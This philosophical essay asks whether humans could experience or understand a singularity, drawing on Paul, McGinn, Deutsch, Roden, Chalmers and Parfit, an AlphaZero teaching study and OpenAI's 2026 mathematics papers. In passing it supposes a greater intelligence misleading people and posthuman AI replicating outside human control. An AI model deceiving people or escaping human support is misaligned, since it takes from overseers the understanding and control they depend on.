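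L. A. Paul examines a different limit in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent tropical fruit, cannot learn its taste from a description. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about. Having a first child is often both. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted and say that no human could understand, but they now judge as vampires. You cannot decide by imagining whether you would enjoy the new life, because you can't imagine it and becoming a vampire would change your tastes.

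In each of these cases the person goes on to have the experience, so not knowing beforehand what something will be like is no reason to think that nobody can experience it. Paul's limit applies only if someone can, because otherwise the person would have nothing to find out.

Critics such as Elizabeth Harman reply that people can learn much about parenthood from parents. Nobody facing the first singularity could consult someone who had lived through an earlier one, so they would be less able to learn about it in advance than anyone in Paul's examples. However, Paul's argument concerns only what an experience is like. Expectant parents can predict that they will lose sleep without knowing how parenthood will feel, and people might similarly predict that a singularity would end most paid work. Paul's argument does not support the stronger claim that nobody could predict even that.

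Kurzweil's merged humans would be in much the same position as the vampires. They could experience the singularity but might not be able to explain it to anyone else.

People might live through an event even if they could never understand it. Plague killed a third or more of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351, and nobody knew which organism caused the disease until Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium in 1894. The survivors still experienced the epidemic, and some wrote about it at length. They also understood parts of it, such as that it spread and that it killed within days. Most writers who compare people with dogs have in mind a failure to understand causes, but people who didn't understand the causes of an event could still see and suffer a great deal of it.

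### An event that leaves nobody behind

If an event kills everyone, its outcome exceeds experience in a stricter sense than those above, because no one is left to experience it. Philosophers have long made the same argument about individual death. Epicurus wrote to his follower Menoeceus around 300 BC that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not present, and once it is present we no longer exist. Wittgenstein held in the *Tractatus* (1921) that death is not an event in life, since "we do not live to experience death". He compared this with the visual field, which has no visible edge.

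Epicurus wanted to show that death is not bad for the person who dies. Many philosophers disagree, including Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1970 that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would have had. Nagel's view is compatible with the narrower point that nobody experiences being dead.

When one person dies, others see it and remember, but no human could do this for the extinction of the whole species. Even a last survivor would not experience it, because humanity would not be extinct while that person lived. An extinction is impossible to witness only if nothing else capable of experience outlives the species. When Martha, the last known passenger pigeon, died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914, people knew that her species had ended.

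Pollman describes Anders's further fear of a "second death", in which the past would disappear along with everyone who could remember it. Anders asked how a past that nobody remembers would differ from one that never was. The difference is that the forgotten past happened. The end-Permian extinction took place long before anyone could know of it, and it would remain a fact if everyone forgot it. Anders still had reason to fear the end of remembering, and of everything that matters to people only because somebody can remember it.

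People could still experience the approach to such an event. Epicurus knew that people suffer from the prospect of death, though he thought this foolish. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), a nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and the people of Melbourne have some months before the fallout reaches them. They understand what is coming and experience everything up to their deaths. If a singularity killed everyone after a takeoff of several years, people could have a similar experience. If the takeoff lasted only hours, most people might not experience it, or might only be confused by what happened on their last day.

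However, people can live through the approach to a catastrophe without being able to tell that it is one, and they can also feel that a catastrophe is approaching when none follows. In October 1962, millions of people spent several days expecting a nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The war never came, but their dread would have been the same if it had started the following week. Anders thought that everyone since Hiroshima has been living in a "grace period" of this kind, whose length nobody knows.

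Each of the three cases below is labeled by what its answer depends on. "Speed" means how long the takeoff lasts, "understanding" means whether people can grasp what a greater-than-human intelligence does, and "survival" means whether anyone lives through the event.

| Sense | Species loss | Nuclear war | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow to notice | Often, without records | No | Only if it takes generations (speed) |
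| Too fast to follow | No | The first hours, but not the aftermath | If it takes hours or days (speed) |
| Too large for any one viewpoint | Yes | Yes, if large | Yes, if the intelligence acts worldwide |
| Impossible to foresee | Not in outline | Not in outline | In detail, and perhaps in outline (understanding) |
| Impossible to understand | No | No | Disputed (understanding) |
| Leaves nobody to experience it | Only if people die out too (survival) | Only if it kills everyone (survival) | Only if nobody lives through it (survival) |

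## Whether humans could understand what a greater intelligence does

People who think that nobody could ever understand a singularity usually argue from a comparison with animals:

1. Animals cannot grasp human affairs.
2. A greater-than-human intelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to animals.
3. So humans could not grasp the affairs of a greater-than-human intelligence.

A lawyer's dog sees her leave for work and come home, but it will never learn what a contract is, however closely it watches. If humans are to a greater intelligence what dogs are to humans, people living after a singularity might see machines and power stations going up around them and never find out what they were for.

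### The animal analogy

In the best-known version of this argument, Vinge wrote that by 1993, science-fiction writers who extrapolated technology seriously felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now it began soon after the present. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit a problem. He thought human ideas of good and evil would not fit the new era because they assume separate minds that change little and communicate slowly. But he thought some ethical notions would still apply and that research could improve people's grasp of them. He was more confident that people could not predict the new era than that they could not understand any of it.

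Simon makes a stronger claim in an aside in his reply to Hartog. One of his examples of unprecedented change is a greater-than-human intelligence that "in principle, remains inaccessible to the human mind". He does not argue for this claim there. Something unprecedented can still be understood. The first radio broadcast had no precedent, for example, and schoolchildren now learn how radio works.

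The first premise is too strong. Chaser, a border collie, learned the names of more than a thousand toys, and most pet dogs can tell when their owners are about to go out. Animals understand some of what people do but miss most of the reasons behind it. This weaker premise supports only the weaker conclusion that people would understand some of what a greater intelligence did.

The second premise doesn't account for language. Nobody can explain a contract to a dog, because dogs lack the language to follow the explanation. People can express indefinitely many thoughts, ask about what they don't follow, and write down arguments too long to hold in mind, so a greater intelligence could try to teach them. If it didn't try, or if it misled them, their failure to understand would be due to its conduct rather than to a limit of the human mind.

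However, language may not be the last threshold of this kind. Nobody knows whether there is a way of thinking as far beyond language as language is beyond barking. If there is, people probably could not describe it, just as a dog cannot describe language.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this possibility precisely in 1989. He called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead to a grasp of it. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and humans may be able to grasp properties that monkeys cannot. A property is no less real, and no more miraculous, because some minds are closed to it. McGinn thought that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Introspection does not reveal the brain, observing the brain does not reveal consciousness, and he argued that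 no concept formed from either source would connect the two.

Applied to a singularity, closure means that a greater intelligence might act on concepts that humans cannot form. Closure could be partial. People might be unable to understand the mathematics such an intelligence used but still understand that it was building a dam.

Daniel Dennett objected that animals make poor examples of cognitive closure. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, so it is not baffled by them, whereas people understand the question that McGinn says they cannot answer. Dennett argued that beings who can understand a question have some reason to expect that they could understand the answer.

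That reason is weaker than it sounds, because an easy question can have an enormous answer. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues proved by computer that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A child can understand the question, but the proof took up 200 terabytes, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Mathematicians understand why the method works. They cannot survey all the cases, but this is a limit of time and memory rather than of concepts.

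### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that the only limits on human understanding are speed and memory. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies that if brains are merely too slow or short of memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He argues that the alternative, that some things can be understood only by a different kind of mind, amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. He calls humans "universal explainers", meaning they can explain anything that can be explained.

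The point about speed and memory rests on the theory of computability. Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine can do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of that machine and enough time and memory. Deutsch argued in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, and an ordinary computer can do the same far more slowly. A greater-than-human intelligence would be a physical system, so by Deutsch's argument a computer could simulate it. A person can carry out a computer's steps by hand, and with enough time and paper could reproduce everything such an intelligence thought.

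The time required makes this hard to apply to actual people. Someone who carried out one step a second, day and night for 80 years, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, roughly as many as one core of a laptop processor completes in a second. A computer can carry out the steps instead, but then the person no longer follows them.

Carrying out steps also doesn't require understanding them. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Philosophers disagree about whether the whole room understands Chinese, but hardly anyone thinks the man does. Someone who worked through a greater intelligence's program by hand would be in the same position as the man.

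Deutsch's defenders say that this criticism misses his claim. alanf, a commenter on LessWrong, points out that Deutsch does not equate being a universal explainer with being a universal computer. If people ever learn to write programs with general intelligence, alanf argues, they will be able to simulate those programs, so any limit on their understanding would have to come from something other than memory and speed. But developers already run AI systems whose inner workings they cannot explain, because they train these systems instead of writing them line by line. The inherited structure of the brain could also limit understanding, since nobody can erase and replace a person's programs the way an engineer can with a computer's.

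An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast put a simpler objection to Deutsch. Between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy. If these people could not explain quantum computing, not every human is a universal explainer. A defender of Deutsch can answer that they lack schooling or interest rather than capacity, but nobody has shown that teaching would enable everyone to explain quantum computing.

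Deutsch's strongest evidence is that people have explained many things evolution did not prepare them to understand, such as the insides of stars, and that nobody has yet proved that anything explicable is beyond human understanding. This counts against being confident that such things exist. But it does not show how much of a greater intelligence's work a particular person, with one lifetime and one brain, could follow.

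### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden holds that nobody could assess posthumans in advance, but people might well understand them once they existed. Posthumans are nonhuman beings that descend from humans or that humans made. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) defines them by their relation to human society and leaves open how clever they are and what they are like inside.

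Roden starts by widening the notion of the human. People depend on languages, cities, legal codes and machines, which in turn depend on people. He calls this network the Wide Human. Anything that depends on the network to function and contributes something to it is part of it, so domesticated animals, mobile phones and even toothbrushes count as "wide humans". A wide descendant is anything that a part of the network, or an earlier wide descendant, brings about through a technical process. An AI system can therefore descend from humans without any biological link to them.

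A disconnection occurs when technical alteration enables such a descendant to function and replicate outside the network, much as a domestic animal can go feral. The descendant and its own wide descendants are then posthuman. (Simon also uses "disconnection", but for a break between two orders of things.) Current AI systems are not posthuman in this sense, since people have to build, maintain and power them.

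By this definition, greater-than-human intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for being posthuman. An extremely intelligent system that still needed people to run its power stations would belong to the Wide Human. In another of Roden's examples, some of our descendants share thoughts without language and eventually lose the capacity for beliefs that a sentence could express. They and we could no longer take part in each other's societies. This split could happen gradually over many lifetimes, and some of these descendants might still be able to talk with us a little.

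Roden gives two reasons why nobody could assess a disconnection beforehand. First, nobody can be sure that a technology is feasible until engineers have a working prototype, and by then the disconnection may have begun. Second, he thinks that disconnections are probably "diachronically emergent", the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term for outcomes that nobody can infer from the initial state of a process and can discover only by letting it run. According to *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract of Roden's argument, a simulation of the process would have to be so powerful that it might set off a singularity itself.

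Roden offers the emergence claim as plausible but does not prove it. The claim also leaves room for rough predictions. His posthumans can maintain and replicate themselves, so we can already infer that they would need energy and materials and might compete with people for both.

However, people may later understand what they could not predict. Humphreys notes that this kind of emergence surprises people only once, because after observing an outcome they can expect it from similar causes. Roden also argues against closure. A being that no human could ever interpret would have to lie outside some fixed boundary of human understanding, and such a boundary would belong to a human essence. Roden rejects essences because scientific explanations do not need them. Biologists, for example, can treat a species as a population with a history instead of as a type with necessary properties. He concludes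 that there is no fixed set of things that humans cannot interpret. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce interfaces, such as people who could think both with and without language.

This argument doesn't rule out limits on understanding, because the structure of a brain can set them even if there are no essences. On this view rats have no essence either, yet no unaltered rat will ever learn calculus. Roden concedes much the same when he allows that posthuman thinking might be incomprehensible to anyone who had not been similarly altered. Unaltered people might then never understand posthumans, while their altered descendants did. By Roden's definition, those descendants would still be wide humans as long as they depended on the network, so whether humans could understand a greater intelligence would depend partly on who counts as human.

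### Unpredictable, not yet understood, never understandable

Writers on the singularity often confuse three claims: that people cannot predict what a greater intelligence will do, that they have not yet understood something it did, and that they never could understand it. Neither of the first two implies the third. Nobody had predicted superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals, before Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in 1911. Physicists did not explain it until 1957, although people were capable of understanding it all along.

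A claim that something can never be understood should also specify who is trying to understand it and with what help. A person couldn't read the whole 200-terabyte proof unaided, but could understand its method and let a computer check the cases.

One successful attempt to understand something shows that humans can understand it, but repeated failures cannot prove that they never could, since the next attempt might succeed. The useful evidence therefore comes from attempts to learn from systems that already outperform people in some field.

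### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas that the program used but people did not, and to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the lines it chose with weaker lines it had considered, and treated each direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two as a candidate concept. They then tested whether a second network that lacked a concept could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently capture them better than human games did. A separate comparison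 gave some evidence that AlphaZero used concepts absent from human play. In samples of 17,184 positions each, its games spanned 8,269 dimensions of one late layer of the network, and human games spanned 7,857.

Three of the grandmasters had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

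| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved. Each test had 12 or 16 puzzles, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then withdrew it to e3. The grandmaster had moved it straight to e3. The seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king and, in one line, makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four afterwards. Another concept, which involved valuing space above material, was not taught successfully. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one, fearing that Black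 would keep an extra pawn or piece. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

The study had only four players, and all of them saw AlphaZero's calculations, so nobody can tell how much they would have improved without them, through practice or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. The way the concepts were selected matters more for the animal analogy. Many of the eliminated concepts may have been familiar ideas or peculiarities of a single position, but the selection would also have removed any that were too hard to teach. Schut and colleagues give good evidence that the best players can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but they did not test whether those players can learn all of it.

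### Proofs that nobody has followed

In mathematics, a computer can verify that a result is correct before anyone understands why. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If the proof passes and the formal statement accurately expresses the intended theorem, the theorem holds even if no human has followed the argument.

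On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions. Mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims, and the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them.

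Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and adds that OpenAI revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and readers have to find any mistakes in the rest themselves.

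Experts disagreed about how readable OpenAI's 700 AI-generated mathematics papers are. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed it to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable.

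These complaints are mostly about bad writing, not about ideas that humans are unable to understand. People can improve the writing. For example, someone edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Human authors also produce proofs that other experts cannot follow. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and mathematicians still dispute it.

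An earlier result shows how people can be confident that a proof is correct without understanding it. On 8 September, OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, reports that the two contain different arguments. At one step, for example, OpenAI's paper relies on a published result that the Lean proof doesn't use. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The machine-checked argument is in code that few people can read, and someone who works through OpenAI's paper instead may be learning an argument that no machine has checked.

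OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Inc. Russia reports that the specialists examining this proof include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Another is a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, decides what to do with it.

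The quantity of work may be a bigger obstacle than its difficulty. OpenAI says an average result in the October release took about as much computation as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. An expert who needed a month to understand each of the 372 groups would need 31 years to get through them all. Mathematicians can share the reading, but if a model produced such a collection every month, they would soon fall far behind. Even if they could understand any result they chose to study, they would understand a shrinking share of the total.

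Mathematicians also seem able to build on such work. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, published in May 2026, has already inspired further research. This is OpenAI's own account, but other mathematicians can check it against the later papers.

AlphaZero and OpenAI's model surpass people in some respects, but they work in fields that people created. Humans invented chess, and they wrote the definitions and most of the famous questions in mathematics. This may be changing. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generated some of its own problems, because the questions seemed too specific for anyone at the company to have thought of. Even so, a mathematician who cannot follow a proof can still understand what it claims to prove, whereas a dog cannot understand what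 a contract says.

These cases count against the idea that people stop understanding a system as soon as it surpasses them, but they are weak evidence about a mind that is far ahead in every field and chooses its own questions. Researchers could learn more by repeating the grandmaster experiment with much stronger chess programs. If players learned less from each stronger program, despite equally careful teaching, the animal analogy would gain support it now lacks.

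## Who would experience the singularity

People can experience an event without understanding it, but they must be present for it. Simon thinks a singularity might replace people with other beings, which would change the subject of experience itself, not just its condition.

The subject of a change is whoever or whatever undergoes it, and need not cause or experience it. In an operation under general anaesthetic, for example, the surgeon causes the change, the patient undergoes it, and a watching nurse experiences it. A new subject of history therefore need not experience its own arrival, and the old subject might still be there to experience it.

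### Better humans and better-than-human beings

In *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, Simon (2018) writes that a historical narrative typically has a central subject, which connects what would otherwise be a list of events. The philosophers of the saddle period wanted to tell the story of history as a whole, and Simon argues that they invented humanity as its subject. Kant wrote in 1784 that people's capacity for reason could develop fully only in the species, not in any individual. Marx and Engels wrote about class struggle instead, but their story also ends with humanity united in a classless society. In Simon's reading, the Enlightenment versions all describe humanity fulfilling a potential it had from the start.

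Simon thinks that posthumans would not fit this story. He calls them "better-than-human", meaning that they would have greater capacities, not better morals. A better human fulfils a human potential, whereas a better-than-human being surpasses anything a human could become. His argument has three steps:

1. A historical narrative needs a subject that remains the same throughout.
2. A better-than-human being is a new subject, not a later state of humanity.
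3. So no single narrative can be the history of both.

He concludes that posthumanity is not humanity's future and that humanity is not posthumanity's past.

The first step is stronger than the claim Simon defends. He leaves open whether a central subject is essential to historical narrative and insists only that such narratives typically require one. A history running from humans to posthumans would therefore be unusual but possible. Later in the article he calls this approach legitimate, but argues against taking it because it makes something radically new look familiar. That is advice about how to write history, so it cannot settle whether posthumans would really be a new subject.

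Many transhumanists would reject the second step. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces their ideas to Enlightenment rational humanism and to writers such as Condorcet, who expected the human lifespan to lengthen with no limit anyone could specify. The twentieth-century biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", hoped for "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

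In reply, Simon compares two definitions in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom compiled in 2003. One refers to "fundamentally improving the human condition", the other to technologies to "overcome fundamental human limitations". In a blog post, Simon describes this as the difference between a betterment *of* the human condition and something better *than* it. He adds that Enlightenment thinkers expected people to improve through better political institutions, which would eventually include everyone.

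The FAQ's wording is weak evidence for such a large difference. Spectacles and vaccines also overcome human limitations, and people who use them remain human. Condorcet hoped for longer lives, so at least one Enlightenment thinker wanted to improve bodies as well as political constitutions. Simon's contrast is more convincing for the boldest transhumanist aims, such as replacing the biological brain.

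Some transhumanists also acknowledge the tension between continuity and radical change. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* splits the word into "trans-humanism", which stresses transhumanism's roots in the Enlightenment, and "transhuman-ism", which stresses going beyond those roots. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) examines mainly American sources from the 1960s onward and finds that transhumanists expect both continuity and radical change. Whether both are possible depends on what would happen to particular people during the transition.

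### Generations and particular lives

No individual undergoes the whole of a slow epochal event. The domestication of cereals, for example, happened to a long series of communities and their crops rather than to any one farmer.

Individual people could live through a fast singularity from start to end. About 60 million of the world's more than eight billion people die each year. At that rate, and assuming that the takeoff itself kills nobody, about 97 per cent of the people alive at the start of a four-year takeoff would still be alive at the end, and most of them would remember the world before it.

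These survivors might have changed very little themselves. In the first half of the nineteenth century, power looms replaced the trade of British hand-loom weavers. The weavers did not develop into power looms, so in Simon's terms the change replaced its subject. They still experienced the change, and they petitioned Parliament for help as their wages fell. People who remained unenhanced could experience a singularity in much the same way.

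Ordinary humans are the least speculative candidates, because they already exist and hardly anyone doubts that they are conscious. Their experience would also be human by any definition. But they would know the new intelligence only through its effects on their work, their surroundings and perhaps their safety. If it did most of its work inside data centres, they might live through the whole takeoff and know of it mainly from news reports.

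### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Someone who became a greater-than-human intelligence could experience the change firsthand. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) considers how a person might become one without dying. In one procedure, tiny robots attach to neurons, learn to reproduce what each neuron does and then take over its function. In his example, they replace 1 per cent of a person's brain every month for 100 months. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the robots would have to replace roughly 330 every second.

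Chalmers supposes that each new part responds to its inputs exactly as the old part did. Dave then behaves just as he would have with his original brain. At the end, his brain is entirely artificial, and he still says he is conscious.

There are three possibilities for what happens to his consciousness. It might vanish all at once when the robots replace some crucial part. But they could replace that part in smaller pieces, and then either his consciousness would fade over several pieces or replacing one tiny piece, perhaps a single neuron, would eliminate it entirely. Chalmers finds the latter extremely unlikely.

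Dave's consciousness might also fade gradually. Halfway through, he might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the red of a sunset. Chalmers thinks it implausible that someone who reasons normally could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that Dave most likely remains fully conscious throughout.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, patients blinded by damage to the visual parts of the brain insist that they can see. They are at best a partial precedent for Dave, because they walk into furniture, whereas nothing in Dave's behaviour goes wrong.

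Dave's testimony cannot show whether his experience has faded, because the new parts make him say whatever he would have said anyway. The argument also assumes that exact substitutes for neurons are possible. Real neurons use energy, clear waste and respond to the chemicals around them, and a device that matched all of this might have to be much more like a living cell than a chip.

The system at the end could be conscious without being Dave, so whether he survives is a separate question. Chalmers argues that Dave does survive, because the change happens in small steps. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain does not seem to turn one person into another, so Dave is still the same person after one month, and the same holds for every later month. If each stage is the same person as the stage before, the last is the same person as the first.

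If the steps are as small as one neuron at a time, anyone who rejects this conclusion would have to say that replacing a single neuron can end a person's life. Alternatively, they could say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave gradually ceases to exist over the 100 months. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

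So far Dave is only an artificial copy of his former self, no cleverer than before. To reach greater-than-human intelligence, he needs better parts, which have to behave differently from the old ones. The argument that he stays conscious because his behaviour doesn't change therefore no longer applies directly. Chalmers instead thinks it reasonable to hold that Dave survives if engineers overhaul his mind one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the last.

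### Copies and what matters in survival

A faster way to upload a person, say Dave, would be to scan his whole brain and run the result on a computer. If the scan leaves his brain intact, there are two candidates for being Dave, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and so keeps his house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy when the original survives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn him into Dave.

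There is also an argument for the opposite conclusion. If Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he should also survive one that takes hours or minutes, and it is hard to see why an instant replacement would differ in principle. A critic can answer that Dave survives the gradual replacement because of its intermediate stages. Many people think a ship stays the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one by one, but not if they build a duplicate from scratch. Chalmers leans towards thinking people could survive the destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

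Philosophers disagree about cases of this kind, such as teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people could survive it, and 31 per cent thought they would die. Of those who held that a person's survival depends on psychological connections, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who held that it depends on the body or brain.

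In *The unimportance of identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit used teletransportation to distinguish two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical (exactly alike) without being numerically identical (the same ball). People who would refuse to be teletransported to Mars think that a mere replica would wake up there, however exactly it resembled them.

Parfit argued that identity may not be what matters here. Suppose surgeons could put each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both halves worked. The original person cannot be identical with both resulting people, because they are two different people. But each has the same relation to him that a sole survivor would have had if the other half had failed. Parfit held that this relation contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even without identity.

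David Lewis, another philosopher, described the case differently, as one of two people who existed all along and shared the stages of their lives before the operation. His account preserves the connection between identity and what matters, but it means that the number of people who exist before the operation can depend on whether it later takes place.

Parfit calls what matters "Relation R". Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, describes it as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can link two stages of a life that have few direct links left.

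Suppose that a gradually enhanced person keeps 95 per cent of these links from one year to the next and that the losses compound. After 20 years she has 36 per cent of them, and after 80 years less than 2 per cent. By then she is still continuous with the person she was, but hardly connected to her. This objection is not specific to enhancement, since a very old unenhanced person may also have little in common with the child he once was. But the longer the change takes, the less the person who reaches the end of it will remember of its beginning.

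An uploaded mind could experience much more of a fast takeoff than other people. If its computer ran it a thousand times faster than a human brain, one day would seem to last almost three years. A takeoff that was too fast for a biological human to follow might even seem slow to the upload.

Chalmers thinks that adequate uploading may not be available in his lifetime, so he considers preserving brains at low temperature in the hope that an intelligence explosion will produce the technology to revive or upload them. Like someone waking from a long coma, a person saved this way would know the world before and after the singularity but would not have experienced the singularity itself.

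### Whether the subject still changes

If Dave survives his gradual enhancement, a biographer could write a single life story that begins with a human child and ends with a greater-than-human intelligence. Something would then have continued through the change, which would contradict the strong version of Simon's claim. *More-than-Human History* (Tamm and Simon, 2020) counts human enhancement among the abrupt transformations that break historical continuity. But an enhancement spread over decades need not be abrupt for the person enhanced, even if the result is very unlike a human being.

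Simon could answer that he is writing about humanity, not Dave. Humanity could cease to be the subject of history even if all its members survived as something else, much as East Germany ceased to exist as a state when it joined the Federal Republic in October 1990, while its roughly 16 million people lived on. The survival of individuals therefore doesn't refute Simon's claim about the collective, but it does show that individuals can experience a change in the collective subject and remain themselves.

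That conclusion depends on whether a person can stop being human and live on. On psychological theories of identity, being human could be a stage that a person outgrows, like childhood. On biological theories, a person is a living organism or depends on a living brain, so Dave would die when too little of his body or brain was left, even if his successor remembered his life. His death would then come at the point where Simon says the history of humanity ends.

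The reply to Simon based on gradual enhancement also works only if greater-than-human intelligence comes from enhancing people. Vinge suspected in 1993 that this would be the easier route, but companies have since made much faster progress with AI. The AI systems they train did not begin as anyone's brain, so if one surpasses people, no person will have turned into it through a series of small steps.

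### Artificial minds

An artificial mind might experience the singularity, but its intelligence would not show that it did. Researchers can judge a system's intelligence by what it can do, such as proving theorems or designing chips. No instrument directly measures whether a system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Chalmers points out that someone who knew everything about a system's physical structure and behaviour could tell whether it was intelligent and still not know whether it had any experience.

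He illustrates the gap with the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but does not know what it is like to see red. Some materialists reply that she lacks only an ability, or that she already knows the same facts in another way. Even so, nobody has a generally accepted theory for determining whether a new kind of system is conscious.

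Asking an AI system whether it has feelings is a poor test of whether it does. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of feelings, so a model can produce a convincing account of pain whether or not it feels any. Developers can also train a model to deny having feelings, so a denial is equally weak evidence.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, propose looking at how systems work inside. Their working assumption is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever material performs it. They derive 14 indicator properties from several scientific theories of human consciousness. The more of these properties a system has, the more seriously they think people should take the possibility that it is conscious.

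One of these theories, global workspace theory, holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that makes it available to all these processes at once. Someone who hears her name across a noisy room, for example, can turn towards the voice, answer and remember it later. The indicators from this theory include separate specialised modules, a bottleneck that forces them to compete, and a way to broadcast the winning information back to them.

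Other indicators come from theories that emphasise feedback within perception or a system's monitoring of its own perceptions. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system of 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with many of the indicators. Others can apply the same method to newer systems, though the 2023 verdict is now old.

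In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported finding workspace-like structure inside a language model. Such evidence is more useful than anything a model writes about its feelings, because it concerns how the model processes information. The finding also weakens the argument that language models cannot be conscious because they have nothing like a workspace.

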